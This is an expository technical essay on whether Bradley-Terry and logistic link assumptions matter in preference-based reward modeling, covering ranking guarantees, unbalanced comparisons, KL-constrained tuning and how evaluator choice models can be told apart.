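Many developers would accept an inaccurate curve if the reward model ranked answers correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that correct ranking is enough when a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer. The paper assumes only that evaluators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the reward difference is larger, which is true of both the logistic and the normal curve.

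The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the argument suggests. In one version, even if a reward model agrees with 99.75% of the labels and evaluators are right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair, the theorem guarantees the right order for at most 75% of pairs. Evaluators agreed with each other only 76% of the time in the OpenAI data and 63% in the Anthropic data, so no reward model could agree with nearly all of their labels. A reward model may still rank answers well under these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

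Tang and colleagues have a more useful result for a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option and unlimited data. It gives the right order under two conditions:

- A better option does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.
- Every option faces the same mix of opponents.

The proof relies on a fitted Bradley–Terry model matching each option's expected wins to its actual wins. When two options face the same mix of opponents, the one with the higher score has the higher expected win rate. So the option with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score, and under the first condition it is also the better option.

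Any strictly increasing link function satisfies the first condition if it is the same for all pairs. A logistic model fitted to evaluators whose choices follow the normal curve therefore ranks the answers correctly if the comparisons are balanced. Xing's three-answer reversal violates the first condition because the best answer does worse against C than the second-best does.

If comparisons are unbalanced, fitting the wrong curve can by itself reverse the order of two answers. Suppose evaluators judge the difference in quality between two answers with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Answer A is better than a reference answer by 2, and evaluators compare the two directly. Answer B is better than the reference by 2.1, but evaluators compare B only with a third answer halfway between B and the reference. A beats the reference 97.7% of the time, so its log odds are 3.76. B beats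 the halfway answer 85.3% of the time, and the halfway answer beats the reference equally often, so B's log odds against the reference add up to 3.52. The fitted softmax model ranks A above B, although B would win 54% of direct comparisons with A.

Tang and colleagues give an example with a much larger error, in which no single link function fits all the pairs. Option 2 would beat option 3 in 60% of comparisons, but the two never meet. Option 3 faces only a weak opponent and beats it 99% of the time, while option 2 faces the strongest option and one of middling strength. The model therefore ranks option 3 above option 2, with scores of 4.60 and 0.89, and more data wouldn't correct the error. This matters for Chatbot Arena because the scores of the two models in a battle have a correlation of 0.37, which means strong models meet strong opponents more often than weak models do.

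Reward models are further from the theorem's conditions. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the neural network has to infer its score from other answers with similar features. The order of the answers then depends on both the curve and how well the network generalizes.

A fitted model can also rank items correctly but get their scores wrong. In simulations from *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), the Bradley–Terry estimate for one item was off by more than 0.16 when the noise differed from the standard logistic. One of the alternative noise distributions was also logistic but had a smaller spread, which stretches all the scores without changing their order.

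*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores in a way that can be interpreted even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. They are the scores whose differences are closest to the true log odds, in the least-squares sense, with every pair weighted equally. How often a platform compares each pair therefore doesn't affect them. The scores can still be in the wrong order, since Xing's example produces the same reversal under this definition.

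### Why tuning needs more than the order

The order of the rewards is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to tune a language model with a limit on KL divergence. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the original model gives each a probability of one third. With a limit of 0.266 nats, the best tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the developer's reward model instead assigns rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the order is unchanged, but tuning under the same limit gives probabilities of 0.687, 0.190 and 0.124. The worst answer appears more often, and the average true reward falls from 1.575 to 1.563.

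That loss is small, but Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a badly wrong curve can matter more. Kallus simulated preferences among ten actions and trained each method on 1,000 comparisons. The true curve was an average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by the same amount. Evaluators who strongly favor whichever answer is on the left would produce a curve like this if the developer randomized the order. With no shift, an answer better by 0.5 wins 88% of the time, but with the largest shift it wins only 51%. Direct preference optimization, which assumes a logistic curve, did well without a shift and got steadily worse as the shift increased. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout.

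The simulation shows that a developer can sometimes avoid choosing a curve. It doesn't show that the difference between a logistic and a normal curve would do much harm in practice, because the shifts were far larger than that difference.

Kallus proves that comparisons can determine rewards up to an overall scale and a constant for each prompt, even if the link function is unknown. The reason is again Cauchy's equation. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two reward gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. How often A beats C then shows how the link function responds when a gap doubles. With enough triples of answers and a wide enough range of gaps, the data determine both the rewards and the link function.

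The proof requires every pair to share the same link function, so learning the curve from labels doesn't solve the problem of unequal attention.

### One curve, several derivations

A good average fit is weak evidence even for the logistic curve. If evaluators follow the normal curve and pick the better answer 89.1% of the time, a logistic model that predicts 88.1% increases the log loss by only 0.0005 nats per comparison. The increase is even smaller for close pairs, which dominate the Arena data. Elo's log loss on that data is about what a perfect forecaster would get if the stronger model had a 63% chance of winning each battle.

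Different ways of choosing can also lead to similar curves. Yamasaki describes the statistician Hal Stern's family of link functions, in which each option scores points at random times and the first to reach a target wins. A target of one point gives the logistic curve. A target of five, as when an evaluator waits for five good points in favor of one answer, gives another curve. If both curves give a 73.1% chance of choosing the higher-reward answer at some reward difference, then at twice that difference the first gives 88.1% and the second 88.9%. Telling them apart would take more than 6,000 comparisons at the larger difference, even if we knew the 73.1% figure exactly.

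Even if a group of evaluators followed the logistic curve perfectly, their labels would fit several explanations equally well: Gumbel noise, reversed Gumbel noise, a KL cost with a uniform default, rational inattention with exchangeable answers, and evidence gathering that stops when one answer is far enough ahead. These explanations all predict the same probability for every pair, so more labels of the same kind can't tell them apart.

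An experiment could distinguish some of the derivations by changing the task while keeping the answers the same. Telling evaluators that the answer on the left is usually better should change their choices under rational inattention, but not under Gumbel noise with fixed utilities. Asking them to reject the worst of three answers would help separate Gumbel noise from a KL cost, and making them decide after a fixed time would test the evidence-gathering account.
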